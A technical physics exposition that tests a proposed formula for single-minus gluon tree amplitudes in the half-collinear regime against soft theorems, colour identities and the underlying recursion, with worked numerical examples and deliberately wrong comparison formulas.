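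The same five arrows can also trace a five-pointed star if each points 144° away from the one before it in the colour order. Triangles of three consecutive corners then have one orientation, and all other triangles have the opposite one. The decay formula gives 0 because its second factor is zero. But V is nonzero for both runs of three gluons, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5, and the eight-term expression gives −2 if the star turns clockwise and +2 if it turns counterclockwise. No relabelling of the decay formula can produce these values, because each of its factors has absolute value at most 1.

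## Applying the soft theorem to each gluon

The second check takes the energy of one gluon to zero. In this limit, an n-gluon amplitude must reduce to an (n − 1)-gluon amplitude multiplied by a known factor. The decay formula gives both amplitudes, so we can test whether they satisfy this relation. A correct formula must pass for every n and every gluon whose energy can go to zero. The test doesn't use recursion (21) or the functions V and V̄.

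### Why diagrams with the soft particle on an external leg dominate

A particle is called soft if its energy is close to zero and hard otherwise. Steven Weinberg derived the soft theorem for photons and gravitons in papers from 1964 and 1965. Strominger's *Lectures on the Infrared Structure of Gravity and Gauge Theory* (2017) credits the older photon version to Francis Low in 1958. The 1965 theorem gives the rate at which any process emits soft photons with total energy below some small limit. Weinberg's *Soft bremsstrahlung* (2019) restates this theorem and explains why it holds.

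When we add an outgoing photon with small momentum q to any process, some diagrams attach it to an external leg, such as an outgoing particle with momentum p. The line between the new vertex and the rest of the diagram then carries momentum p + q. Since the outgoing particle and the photon are both on-shell, this line's propagator is 1/(2p·q), which diverges as q goes to zero. In the other diagrams, the photon attaches to an internal line. This also adds a propagator, but internal lines are normally off-shell, so the new denominator stays away from zero. The diagrams with the photon on an external leg therefore dominate.

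In each of these diagrams, the new vertex contributes the charge e of the particle times ε·p, where ε is the photon's polarisation vector. The rest of the diagram belongs to the process without the photon. Adding up all the external legs multiplies the original amplitude by the soft factor

Σ_k e_k (ε·p_k) / (p_k·q),

with a minus sign for each incoming particle.

The amplitude can't change when ε shifts by a multiple of q. Such a shift changes the soft factor by the total outgoing charge minus the total incoming charge, so charge must be conserved. Weinberg (1964) used this argument in *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory* to derive charge conservation. He assumed only that amplitudes obey special relativity and have the same poles as in perturbation theory, with residues that factor in the same way. The theorem is therefore more general than any method of adding up diagrams.

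### Only the two neighbours matter

In a colour-ordered gluon amplitude, the soft gluon can attach to only two external legs, its neighbours in the order. *On the soft limit of tree-level string amplitudes* (2016) writes the amplitude as one singular term for each neighbour plus a remainder, and finds the leading part of the remainder from gauge invariance. For a soft gluon between a and b, the soft factor is proportional to

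(ε·p_b)/(p_b·q) − (ε·p_a)/(p_a·q).

The minus sign comes from the colour-ordered vertex. It also makes the factor gauge invariant, because replacing ε with q gives 1 − 1 = 0, as *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory* (2023) points out. The terms from the two neighbours cancel each other, so no sum over charges is needed.

For a soft gluon s with positive helicity, the factor in terms of spinors is

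⟨ab⟩ / (⟨as⟩⟨sb⟩).

The denominator of the Parke-Taylor formula contains ⟨as⟩⟨sb⟩ when gluon s is present and ⟨ab⟩ when it is absent, so the soft factor is ⟨ab⟩/(⟨as⟩⟨sb⟩). This factor doesn't depend on the helicities of a and b, which *Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (2026) attributes to the classical nature of a soft gluon. The same factor therefore applies to single-minus amplitudes.

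### The soft factor in the half-collinear regime

When all the angle brackets vanish, ⟨ab⟩/(⟨as⟩⟨sb⟩) becomes 0/0. As in the recursion, we have to keep the iε until the end. Guevara and colleagues give the starting point in a footnote. If gluon n is soft, its neighbours are n − 1 and 1, and the soft factor is

S = (⟨1r⟩/⟨nr⟩) × [n1]/((p_n + p_1)² + iε) − (⟨n−1,r⟩/⟨nr⟩) × [n,n−1]/((p_n + p_n−1)² + iε),

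where r is the reference spinor of the soft gluon. They don't show the steps from here to the half-collinear result, but there are only a few.

In the frame where λ_i = (1, z_i), choose r = (0, 1). Then ⟨ir⟩ is the same number for every gluon, and both ratios in front equal 1. Since (p_n + p_1)² = z_n1 [n1], the first fraction simplifies in the same way as the two-gluon current did, and so does the second:

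S = 1/(z_n1 + iε sg_n1) − 1/(z_n,n−1 + iε sg_n,n−1).

Each term splits into a principal value and a delta function:

S = PV(1/z_n1) − PV(1/z_n,n−1) − (i/2) [sg_n1 δ(z_n1) − sg_n,n−1 δ(z_n,n−1)].

This expression multiplies the amplitude for gluons 1 to n − 1, which contains delta functions that set z_n−1 equal to z_1. The two principal values are therefore equal and cancel. The two delta functions become the same one, δ(z_1 − z_n). Their coefficients add, because sg_n,n−1 = −sg_n−1,n:

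S = −i × ½ (sg_n−1,n + sg_n1) × δ(z_1 − z_n).

At generic momenta, only the principal values remain, and they combine into the usual ratio of angle brackets.

It remains to match the other factors of the complete amplitudes. The n-gluon amplitude has one more collinear delta function than the (n − 1)-gluon amplitude, and S supplies it. The n-gluon amplitude also has a factor of i^(2−n), while the smaller one has i^(3−n). The −i in S equals i^(−1), which makes up the difference. In the delta function for momentum conservation, the contribution of gluon n drops out as ω_n goes to zero. What is left is a relation between stripped amplitudes, equation (28) of the paper:

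A_1...n → ½ (sg_n−1,n + sg_n1) A_1...n−1 as ω_n → 0.

The order of the limits matters here as well. Dividing by [n1] replaced ε with ε/|[n1]|, and |[n1]| is proportional to ω_n. This ratio is small only if ε goes to zero before ω_n does. In the opposite order, each fraction in S would go to zero and the soft factor would vanish.

The usual soft factor grows as 1/ω_n, but this one is always 1, 0 or −1. The difference comes from the choice of frame. With λ_n = (1, z_n), the polarisation vector of a plus-helicity gluon is proportional to its frequency, which cancels the pole. Guevara and colleagues also give the amplitude in a frame with dimensionless polarisation vectors, where an extra factor of |ω_1/(ω_2 ω_3 ⋯ ω_n)| restores the 1/ω_n.

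For any other soft gluon k with positive helicity, the same derivation gives the soft factor ½(sg_k−1,k + sg_k,k+1). If we draw the arrows λ̃_1, …, λ̃_n as a closed polygon, gluon k is a very short side, and the two signs give the directions of the turns at its ends. If both turns are clockwise, the factor is +1. If both are counterclockwise, it is −1. If they are in opposite directions, the amplitude goes to zero.

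### Testing the soft factor outside R1

One step in Weinberg's argument needs rechecking in the half-collinear regime, where every internal line has P² = 0. Strominger's lectures explain that a soft photon attached to an internal line gives no pole because internal lines are never on-shell. In the half-collinear regime, attaching a soft gluon with momentum q to an internal line produces the propagators 1/(P² + iε) and 1/((P + q)² + iε), which approach the same pole as q goes to zero.

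The argument probably still holds because the iε puts both poles on the same side of the real axis, so an integral across them stays finite. On an internal line, the vertex contributes a square bracket containing λ̃_n, which goes to zero with ω_n, so the diagram vanishes. On an external leg, the vertex has the same small factor, but the propagator grows as 1/ω_n and cancels it. However, this reasoning treats each line separately, and the lines of a diagram are not independent.

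The explicit expressions for four and five gluons allow a direct test. When ω_4 goes to zero, gluons 1, 2 and 3 conserve momentum among themselves, so [23] = [12]. The four-gluon amplitude becomes

½ (sg_12 sg_34 + sg_23 sg_41) → ½ (sg_34 + sg_41) sg_12.

Since A_123 = sg_12, this is the soft theorem for n = 4.

The eight-term expression for five gluons works out too. As ω_5 goes to zero, gluons 1 to 4 conserve momentum among themselves. This turns sg_2,34 into sg_12, sg_3,45 into sg_34, and both sg_23,4 and sg_1,23 into sg_41. Four of the eight terms then cancel in pairs, including the two that contain sg_34,5. The other four are

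¼ [sg_51 (sg_23 sg_41 + sg_12 sg_34) + sg_45 (sg_12 sg_34 + sg_23 sg_41)],

which factors into ½(sg_45 + sg_51) × A_1234.

Neither calculation assumes R1, so both cover the whole half-collinear regime except the walls. Both treat only the last gluon in the list, but cyclicity extends the results to the others. For larger n, the claim that the general solution satisfies the soft theorem depends on a calculation the authors have not published.

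### Gluons n and 2

We test the decay formula by taking one frequency to zero with the slopes fixed and checking how each factor ½(sg_m,m+1 + sg_1,2...m) changes.

If gluon n is soft, only the last factor contains it explicitly. Momentum conservation gives [1, 2…n−1] = [n1], so this factor is

½ (sg_n−1,n + sg_n1).

This factor is exactly the soft factor, even when ω_n is not small. The limit changes the other factors only through λ̃_1, which has to balance all the other arrows. When gluon n disappears, λ̃_1 becomes minus the sum of λ̃_2 to λ̃_n−1, and the remaining n − 3 factors are the decay formula for n − 1 gluons.

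If gluon 2 is soft, the first factor, ½(sg_23 + sg_12), is the soft factor for a gluon between 1 and 3. In each later factor, λ̃_2 drops out of the sum λ̃_2 + … + λ̃_m, so sg_1,2...m becomes sg_1,3...m. These later factors form the decay formula for the list 1, 3, …, n, so gluon 2 is as easy to check as gluon n.

### A gluon in the middle of the list

A gluon k between 3 and n − 1 is harder because it appears explicitly in two neighbouring factors, and these have to merge into one. Write

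- a = sg_k−1,k and b = sg_k,k+1 for the two signs that compare gluon k with its neighbours;
- B = sg_1,2...k−1 for the sign that compares the average slope up to gluon k − 1 with the overall average.

As ω_k goes to zero, gluon k stops affecting the average, so sg_1,2...k also becomes B. The two factors turn into

¼ (a + B)(b + B).

In the amplitude without gluon k, gluons k − 1 and k + 1 are neighbours and share one factor, ½(sg_k−1,k+1 + B). The soft theorem therefore requires the product above to equal

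½ (a + b) × ½ (sg_k−1,k+1 + B).

If a and b differ, then a + b = 0 and the required value is zero. The decay formula also gives zero, because B must equal either a or b, and the factor with the other sign vanishes.

Now suppose a = b. The decay formula gives ¼(a + B)², which is 1 if B = a and 0 otherwise. The required value is a × ½(sg_k−1,k+1 + B). In R1, the signs compare slopes, so a = b means the slope falls or rises twice in a row. Gluons k − 1 and k + 1 are then in the same order, so sg_k−1,k+1 = a. The required value is therefore ½(1 + aB), which is also 1 if B = a and 0 otherwise.

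This is the only place where the test needs R1. Outside R1, the path can turn clockwise by 120° at each end of gluon k's arrow. The total turn of 240° clockwise gives the same final direction as a 120° counterclockwise turn, so sg_k−1,k+1 is −1 although a and b are both +1. The two expressions then disagree, as expected, because the formula doesn't apply outside R1.

A soft gluon is a tiny step on the path formed by the arrows of gluons 2 to n. The two vertices it joins have almost merged, so both are on the same side of the chord. If the step's slope is between those of its neighbours, it cuts off a corner, and the path turns the same way at both ends. The amplitude then gains a factor of +1 if the vertices are above the chord, or −1 if they are below it. If the step's slope is higher or lower than those of both neighbours, the path turns one way and then the other. One of these turns must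 be away from the chord, which makes the amplitude zero.

The limiting configuration must not lie on a wall. For example, B has no definite value if [1, 2…k−1] vanishes once gluon k is removed.

The five-gluon example with slopes 1, 6, 3 and 0 for gluons 2 to 5 shows all of these cases. When every frequency is 1, the amplitude is −1. In each row below, one frequency goes to zero while the other three stay at 1.

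| Soft gluon | Soft factor | Amplitude without it | Required limit | Decay formula in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Gluon 3 has a higher slope than both of its neighbours, so the amplitude must go to zero when gluon 3 becomes soft. The decay formula gives −1 until ω_3 falls to 1/9. At that point, the average slope of gluons 2 and 3 drops below the overall average, so the second factor vanishes and the amplitude jumps to zero.

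### Shrinking ω_3 with four gluons

With four gluons, we can follow such a jump through every bracket. Let gluons 2 and 4 have frequency 1 and slopes 0 and 5, and let gluon 3 have slope 12. Momentum conservation then gives

[12] = −5 − 12ω_3, [23] = −12ω_3, [34] = 7ω_3 and [41] = 7ω_3 − 5.

| ω_3 | [12] | [23] | [34] | [41] | A_1234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17 | −12 | 7 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −14.6 | −9.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
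| 0.7 | −13.4 | −8.4 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −6.2 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −4.3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −5.12 | −0.12 | 0.07 | −4.93 | 0 |

As ω_3 goes to zero, the brackets [23] and [34] shrink in proportion to ω_3 but keep their opposite signs. The soft factor ½(sg_23 + sg_34) is therefore zero, so the amplitude must vanish in the limit. It is zero once ω_3 falls below 5/7, where [41] changes sign.

If gluon 3 has slope 3 instead, the slopes rise from gluon 2 to gluon 4. Both signs and the soft factor are then −1. The amplitude without gluon 3 is A_124 = sg_12 = −1, so the required limit is +1. The decay formula gives +1 for every positive ω_3, because no bracket changes sign as ω_3 varies.

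These examples show how small a frequency has to be before the theorem applies. The stripped amplitude reaches its limit exactly at the last wall and stays there, rather than approaching it gradually.

For the same reason, the next term in the soft expansion adds nothing to the test inside a chamber. This term is also universal, but it differentiates the smaller amplitude with respect to the spinors λ̃ of the soft gluon's neighbours, and the derivative of a constant is zero. By contrast, the leading and subleading soft theorems together completely determine ordinary gluon amplitudes at tree level, according to earlier work cited in *Can Locality, Unitarity, and Hidden Zeros Completely Determine Tree-Level Amplitudes?* (2026).

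### Why gluon 1 cannot go soft alone

The test can't include gluon 1 in R1, where its frequency balances the frequencies of all its decay products:

−ω_1 = ω_2 + ω_3 + … + ω_n.

Every term on the right is positive, so if ω_1 goes to zero, they must all go to zero too, just as a particle's decay products can have no energy if the particle has none. No hard gluons then remain to form a smaller amplitude.

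Changing the frame doesn't help. For gluon 1 to become soft while the others don't, the vectors λ̃_2, …, λ̃_n would have to sum to zero. In R1, they all lie on one side of a line through the origin, so their sum can approach zero only if they all approach that line. They would then be parallel, so every square bracket would vanish and the limit would lie on every wall.

Outside R1, gluon 1 can go soft alone, but the soft theorem is a weak check there. Gluon 1 is the only one with negative helicity, so removing it leaves only positive-helicity gluons. Their tree amplitude is zero, since every light-cone tree has at least one external minus leg. The 1/ω_1 term of the soft expansion and the term after it must therefore vanish. The complete amplitude agrees with this, since it is proportional to |ω_1| in the frame with dimensionless polarisation vectors.

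## Which wrong formulas each check would catch

One way to measure a check is to give it a formula with a known mistake. Consider

W_1...n = 2^(2−n) × (sg_23 + sg_31) (sg_34 + sg_41) ⋯ (sg_n−1,n + sg_n1).

W is an artificial example that nobody has proposed as the amplitude, but a plausible slip would produce it. The second sign in each factor of the decay formula, sg_1,2...m, equals the sign of [m+1…n, 1] by momentum conservation. In R1, this sign compares z̃_1 with the average slope of all the gluons after m. W keeps only the first of those gluons, m + 1.

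### A wrong formula with one correct soft limit

For three gluons, W is ½(sg_23 + sg_31). Momentum conservation makes [12], [23] and [31] equal, so W equals sg_12, the correct value. If gluon n goes soft, the last factor of W equals the soft factor, and the other factors become W for n − 1 gluons. W therefore satisfies the soft theorem for gluon n at every n. Guevara and colleagues write out only the soft limit of gluon n, in their equation (28).

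W first goes wrong at four gluons. Let gluons 2, 3 and 4 have frequency 1 and slopes 3, 2 and 0, so that ω_1 = −3 and z̃_1 = 5/3. The six brackets are

[12] = 4, [23] = 1, [34] = 2, [41] = 5, [31] = −1 and [24] = 3.

The first factor of W contains sg_23 + sg_31 = 1 − 1, so W is 0. The recursion gives 1 at this point.

The soft limits of the other two plus gluons expose the mistake. In each row below, one frequency goes to zero while the other two stay at 1.

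| Soft gluon | Soft factor | Amplitude without it | Required limit | W in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

As gluon 3 becomes soft, z̃_1 = (3 + 2ω_3)/(2 + ω_3). This is below 2 for every positive ω_3, so [31] stays negative and W stays at 0. As gluon 4 becomes soft, z̃_1 = 5/(2 + ω_4) rises past 2 at ω_4 = ½, and W jumps to the correct value before ω_4 reaches 0. The jump happens where [31] = 0, which is not a wall of the true amplitude.

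Boucher-Veronneau and Larkoski (2011) warn of this flaw in *Constructing Amplitudes from Their Soft Limits*. They study a method called inverse soft, which builds a larger amplitude by multiplying a smaller one by a soft factor. A single product guarantees the correct soft limit only for the added gluon. One product is enough for the Parke-Taylor amplitudes, but in general the method has to add up several. They use such sums to construct all gluon and graviton tree amplitudes with up to seven particles.

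Testing W at one random point could easily miss the mistake. If the plus gluons have equal frequencies, a four-gluon value depends only on the order of the three slopes and on whether the middle slope is above or below the average, which gives 12 cases. W is right in 8 of them. If the slopes are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is, one comparison with the recursion misses the mistake with probability 2/3, and ten comparisons all miss it with probability of about 1.7%.

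### Tests that come from colour

The other four properties on the paper's list follow from how colour enters the full amplitude. The colour factor for each ordering of the gluons is the trace of a product of matrices, one per gluon.

- **Cyclicity.** A trace stays the same when the first matrix moves to the end of the product.
- **Reflection.** Reversing the order turns every diagram into its mirror image, and each cubic vertex changes sign. A single-minus tree has n − 2 of them, which gives a factor of (−1)^n.
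- **U(1) decoupling.** If the identity matrix replaces the matrix of gluon 1, that gluon behaves like a photon and doesn't interact with the others. Its position no longer affects the trace, so the amplitudes for all its positions must add up to zero.
- **Kleiss-Kuijf relations.** Physicists can also write the colour factors in terms of the structure constants, the numbers that describe how the matrices fail to commute. *Regge factorization of tree-level QCD amplitudes* (2025) derives the relations by requiring the two ways of writing the same amplitude to agree.

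The four-gluon point above tests all of these. Both formulas apply to any order of the plus gluons after relabelling, and the table gives their values for all six orders that start with gluon 1.

| Order | Decay formula | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0 | −1 |

The last three orders are the first three reversed, so reflection requires rows 1 and 4, rows 2 and 5, and rows 3 and 6 to agree. The decay formula passes this check, but W fails because W_1234 = 0 and W_1432 = 1. Rows 3 and 6 also differ for W. U(1) decoupling requires the first three rows to add up to zero. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the decay formula and −1 for W.

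The path picture already proved reflection for the decay formula at every n, and a similar argument proves U(1) decoupling. If gluons 2 to n are arranged around a circle in their colour order, each term in the sum puts gluon 1 into a different one of the n − 1 gaps. A gap is marked plus if the slope falls across it and minus if the slope rises. Each gap also has a height, measured from the chord, which changes by ω_i(z̃_i − z̃_1) across gluon i. The heights return to their starting value after a full circle, and moving gluon 1 only shifts them all by the same amount.

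The decay formula is nonzero with gluon 1 in a given gap only if every higher gap is plus and every lower gap is minus. Both kinds of gap exist, since the slopes can't fall or rise all the way around a circle. If some minus gap is higher than some plus gap, every term in the sum is zero. Otherwise, the amplitude is nonzero for exactly two positions of gluon 1, the highest minus gap and the lowest plus gap. The second position has one more minus gap below it, so the two amplitudes have opposite signs and cancel. These are the terms 1 and −1 in the table.

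The Kleiss-Kuijf relations are more general. Choose two gluons, such as 1 and n, and split the others into a list α between them and a list β after them. *Note on Cyclic Sum and Combination Sum of Color-ordered Gluon Amplitudes* (2011) gives the relation as

A(1, α, n, β) = ± Σ A(1, σ, n),

with a plus sign if β has an even number of gluons and a minus sign if it has an odd number. The sum covers every way of merging α with the reversed list β while keeping the order within each. An empty α gives reflection, and a β with one gluon gives U(1) decoupling, as *U(1)-decoupling, KK and BCJ relations in N=4 SYM* (2010) shows. For four gluons, the relation is equivalent to U(1) decoupling, according to an exercise in *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013).

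A six-gluon case with α = 2, 3 and β = 4, 5 has six terms on the right. Give gluons 2 to 6 frequency 1 and slopes 15, 4, 10, 0 and 11, so that z̃_1 = 8. The decay formula gives 0 for the order 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 5 on the left. On the right, it gives

| Order | Decay formula | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 4, 2, 3, 6 | −1 | −1 |
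| 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0 | −1 |

The decay formula's values add up to zero, as the relation requires. W also gives 0 on the left, and its values add up to zero too, even though two of its six values on the right are wrong. A wrong formula can therefore satisfy a long identity at one point by accident.

Cyclicity and reflection leave (n − 1)!/2 distinct gluon orderings, which is 60 for six gluons. The Kleiss-Kuijf relations reduce this to (n − 2)!, or 24. According to *Color Decompositions of the Two Loop Amplitudes of Yang-Mills theory* (2026), no other linear relations with constant coefficients hold for all helicities. The Bern-Carrasco-Johansson relations reduce the number further for ordinary amplitudes, but their coefficients are squared momenta such as (p_1 + p_4)², which all vanish in the half-collinear regime. The relations then become 0 = 0 and cannot catch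 a wrong formula.

### What cyclicity adds

Because the decay formula singles out gluon 1, Guevara and colleagues use cyclicity to extend it to regions where another gluon decays. With four gluons, nearly every configuration belongs to two of these regions, so the extended formula isn't guaranteed to pass the test, as it would be if they never overlapped.

At the point with slopes 3, 2 and 0, for example, the line through the origin with slope 1.8 separates λ̃_4 = (1, 0) from the other three arrows, so gluon 4 can also be the decaying gluon. The formula must then give the same value whether gluon 1 or gluon 4 is treated as the decaying one, and it does, since A_1234 = A_4123 = 1. W fails this check because W_1234 = 0 and W_4123 = 1.

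For four and five gluons, the decay formula must give the same result wherever two regions overlap, because the general solution is cyclic. For more gluons, the assurance that it does so depends on the authors' unpublished check or on the supersymmetry argument of Brandhuber and colleagues.

### Mistakes that every colour test misses

The colour identities compare amplitudes with the same number of gluons at the same momenta, and every term contains exactly one amplitude. If a formula satisfies them, so does any multiple of it, even if the multiple depends on the number of gluons. The textbook value of zero also satisfies them.

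With four gluons, the soft theorem already rules out a formula that always gives zero. The three-gluon amplitude is ±1, so when gluon 4 becomes soft with slopes 3, 2 and 0, the four-gluon amplitude must approach 1. The soft theorem would also catch a missing factor of ½ per gluon, because it fixes the ratio between the amplitudes with n and n − 1 gluons. It would miss a constant factor shared by every n, but checking the formula against the three-gluon amplitude would catch that error.

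### Do the soft limits determine the amplitude?

For four gluons in R1, they do if we know the three-gluon amplitude and the positions of the walls. If A_1234 can change only where one of the six brackets vanishes, it has a single value in each of the 12 cases described above (six orders of the slopes, each with the middle slope above or below z̃_1).

In every case, the gluon with the middle slope can go soft without crossing a wall. As its frequency shrinks, z̃_1 moves away from that gluon's slope but stays between the highest and lowest slopes. No bracket changes sign, so the amplitude already equals its soft limit, which is the soft factor times a three-gluon amplitude. With slopes 3, 2 and 0, the middle gluon is gluon 3, and the result is 1 × A_124 = 1.

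The argument uses all three soft limits because the middle slope can belong to gluon 2, 3 or 4. By the same argument, W can't satisfy all three. W changes only where a bracket vanishes, so if it satisfied them all, it would have to equal the true amplitude everywhere in R1.

For larger n, a similar result holds if the amplitude in R1 depends only on the 2(n − 2) signs in the decay formula. In the path picture, these signs give the turn at each interior vertex and the vertex's side of the chord. Every combination of signs that occurs in R1 also occurs arbitrarily close to a soft limit:

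- Suppose two neighbouring interior vertices, P_k−1 and P_k, are on the same side of the chord. Keep every slope fixed, including z̃_1, and shrink ω_k. To make the path end on the chord again, multiply the frequencies of all the later gluons by a common factor. This factor stays positive because P_k−1 and P_k are on the same side. The heights from P_k onward change by the same factor, so no vertex changes sides. The turns don't change either, because the slopes are fixed.
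- If there is no such pair, the vertices alternate between the two sides. Gluon 2 can then go soft if ω_3 shrinks enough to keep P_3 at the same height. Again, no vertex changes sides and no slope changes.

The soft limits and the three-gluon amplitude therefore determine the amplitude throughout R1, by induction on n. If a limit lands on a wall of the smaller amplitude, changing the slopes slightly avoids the wall.

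### Where the walls come from

The recursion gives the positions of the walls, which the soft theorem doesn't. It builds the amplitude from signs of brackets and, in R1, reduces the list of brackets to those in the decay formula.

An artificial example shows how much this assumption matters. It doubles the correct four-gluon amplitude wherever the largest of the six brackets is less than ten times the smallest in absolute value. With slopes 3, 2 and 0, the brackets range in size from 1 to 5, so the altered amplitude is 2 instead of 1. In any soft limit, only the three brackets that contain the soft gluon go to zero, so the doubling stops before the limit and the soft theorem holds. The colour identities also hold, because the amplitudes for all orders double together. This wrong amplitude has all five properties on the paper's list, and only the recursion excludes it.

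In *Scattering Amplitudes from Soft Theorems and Infrared Behavior*, Rodina (2018) studies the same problem for ordinary gluon amplitudes. If two candidates satisfy the same soft theorems, their difference must be small in every soft limit. He assumes that each candidate is a sum of fractions with tree-diagram propagators as denominators and n − 2 powers of momentum in the numerators. For more than six gluons, a nonzero difference that is small in every soft limit would need at least n + 4 powers, so the two candidates must be equal.

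This proof doesn't cover the stripped amplitude, which is a step function, not a fraction of that kind. The inverse-soft results don't carry over directly either. Boucher-Veronneau and Larkoski justify their method with the Britto-Cachazo-Feng-Witten (BCFW) recursion, which rebuilds an amplitude from its poles in a complex parameter that shifts the momenta. Brandhuber and colleagues explain that this recursion misses single-minus amplitudes because, in the half-collinear regime, the shifted propagators have zero denominators for every value of the parameter, which leaves no isolated poles to use.

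For gravity, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* does construct the amplitude from soft limits. It starts from the three-graviton amplitude and adds one graviton at a time with a tower of soft theorems. Each step is valid only if the new graviton's frequency is very small. The paper extends the result by assuming that the amplitude is analytic throughout a region without walls, and uses the recursion to show that the region has none. Its authors don't know whether the construction works outside the decay region.

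For gluons outside R1, the leading soft theorem can miss a wrong formula even when its walls are correct. This happens at the five-pointed star, where the amplitude is 2 or −2. For every gluon k in the star, [k+1, k+2] and [k, k+2] + [k+1, k+2] have opposite signs. They would become equal if gluon k became soft, so at least one would have to reach zero first. The chamber that contains the star therefore touches no soft limit, and a formula that gave 0 there would pass every soft test for five gluons. U(1) decoupling would catch the error, because only one of the four orders in its sum traces a star.

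### Which check finds which error

The table applies the checks to six errors. The wrong sign is −sg_12 instead of sg_12 in the first factor for n ≥ 4. The wrong chamber value affects a single combination of signs in the four-gluon formula. The wrong chamber boundary is the doubled amplitude above. The last error is a factor of 2π for every delta function in the derivation of recursion (21), which would carry over into the resulting formula.

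| Error | Recursion (21) | Three-gluon value | Soft limit of gluon n | Soft limits of all plus gluons | Reflection and U(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong factor (W) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong chamber value | yes | no | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Wrong chamber boundary | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Wrong overall normalisation (factor of 2 for every n) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
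| Wrong recursion (extra factors of 2π) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The soft limit of gluon 4 detects a wrong chamber value only if the chamber touches that limit, which requires [12] and [23] to have the same sign. U(1) decoupling always detects a wrong value, because every gluon ordering uses the same function, so the errors in the sum have the same size and sign and can't cancel.

The recursion check misses the sixth error because it assumes recursion (21) is correct. The soft theorem would reveal it, because each additional gluon adds a delta function and so a factor of 2π. This works only if the soft factor has the correct normalisation.

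## Assumptions the two checks share, and tests by other methods

The recursion and soft-theorem checks both start from propagators with +iε, multiply distributions such as δ(x) and PV(1/x), use the frame where λ_i = (1, z_i), and remove the same factor from the complete amplitude, given in equation (15) of the paper. A mistake in any of these steps could affect both checks in the same way. Papers published since February test some of the steps by other methods.

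### The four-gluon amplitude in light-cone gauge

The most direct recalculation is in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, which works in light-cone gauge and doesn't use the master identity. It replaces the propagator of each internal line with δ(p²), a step called cutting the line.

Two diagrams contribute to A_1234. In one of them, gluons 1 and 2 meet at one vertex and gluons 3 and 4 at the other, and the vertices contribute the factors [12] and [34]. Since (p_3 + p_4)² = ⟨34⟩[34], cutting the line between the vertices gives

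δ(⟨34⟩[34]) = δ(⟨34⟩) / |[34]|.

Multiplying by [34] leaves sg_34 δ(⟨34⟩). This delta function makes the λ's of gluons 3 and 4 proportional, so momentum conservation takes the same form as for three particles. The momentum-conserving delta function, written in terms of angle brackets, contains 1/|[12]|, which turns [12] into sg_12. The other diagram gives sg_23 sg_41 in the same way.

The sum, sg_12 sg_34 + sg_23 sg_41, is twice the stripped amplitude of Guevara and colleagues only because of a difference in convention. The delta-function term of a propagator is −(i/2) δ(p²), and the light-cone calculation drops the coefficient −i/2 to keep the expressions short. Restoring it supplies the missing ½, and the −i is part of the factor i^(2−n).

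### Products of distributions

For five gluons, the light-cone paper cuts only one of the five diagrams, the one where gluon 2 meets gluon 3 and gluon 4 meets gluon 5. The result, sg_23 sg_45 sg_1,23, is one of the eight terms that Guevara and colleagues print for A_12345. Cutting the other four diagrams gives four more of their terms:

sg_12 sg_34 sg_12,34, sg_34 sg_51 sg_2,34, sg_45 sg_12 sg_12,3 and sg_51 sg_23 sg_23,4.

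That leaves three terms, which come from products of two principal values. Such products don't obey ordinary algebra. In the paper's normalisation of the delta function,

PV(1/x) PV(1/y) = PV(1/(x + y)) × [PV(1/x) + PV(1/y)] − ¼ δ(x) δ(y).

For ordinary fractions, the equation holds without the last term, so a calculation that treated principal values as ordinary fractions would omit the three terms. In the five-gluon example with slopes 1, 6, 3 and 0, the five cut diagrams add up to −5 and the other three terms add up to +1. The total is −4, and dividing by 4 gives the correct amplitude, −1. The cut diagrams alone would give −5/4.

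The soft theorem would reveal this mistake. If the slopes fall steadily from gluon 2 to gluon 5, all the brackets in the eight-term expression are positive, and the cut diagrams alone give 5/4. They still give 5/4 as gluon 5 becomes soft, but the theorem requires 1 in that limit. We can therefore use each check to test the other here, because the recursion multiplies all n − 3 propagators of a diagram, whereas the soft theorem adds one gluon, and one delta function, at a time.

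Both checks also send ε to zero before another quantity, which is P² in the recursion and ω_n in the soft theorem. Reversing the order in either check would make its result zero. If only one order were wrong, the checks would disagree at four gluons. If both were wrong, the recursion would also give zero for three gluons, which contradicts the known three-gluon amplitude.

### Changing the iε prescription

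In ordinary spacetime, +iε comes from putting events in order of time. Klein space has two time directions and no such order, so +iε is a choice there. The light-cone paper shows what other choices would do, by writing a general propagator as

PV(1/p²) − (i/2) α(p) δ(p²).

The Feynman prescription has α = 1, the principal value alone has α = 0, and −iε has α = −1. In Klein space, a change of frame can turn any nonzero massless momentum into any other. So α must be a constant unless the prescription singles out a frame.

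Each cut propagator then brings a factor of α. The four-gluon amplitude becomes α times the usual one, and the five-gluon amplitude becomes

¼ × [α² × (the five cut terms) + (the other three terms)].

The soft factor has one delta function, so it is also multiplied by α. For four gluons, the soft theorem holds for every α because each side has one factor of α. For five gluons with steadily falling slopes, the amplitude is (5α² − 1)/4, but the soft theorem requires α × α = α². These agree only if α² = 1, which excludes the principal value and leaves +iε and −iε.

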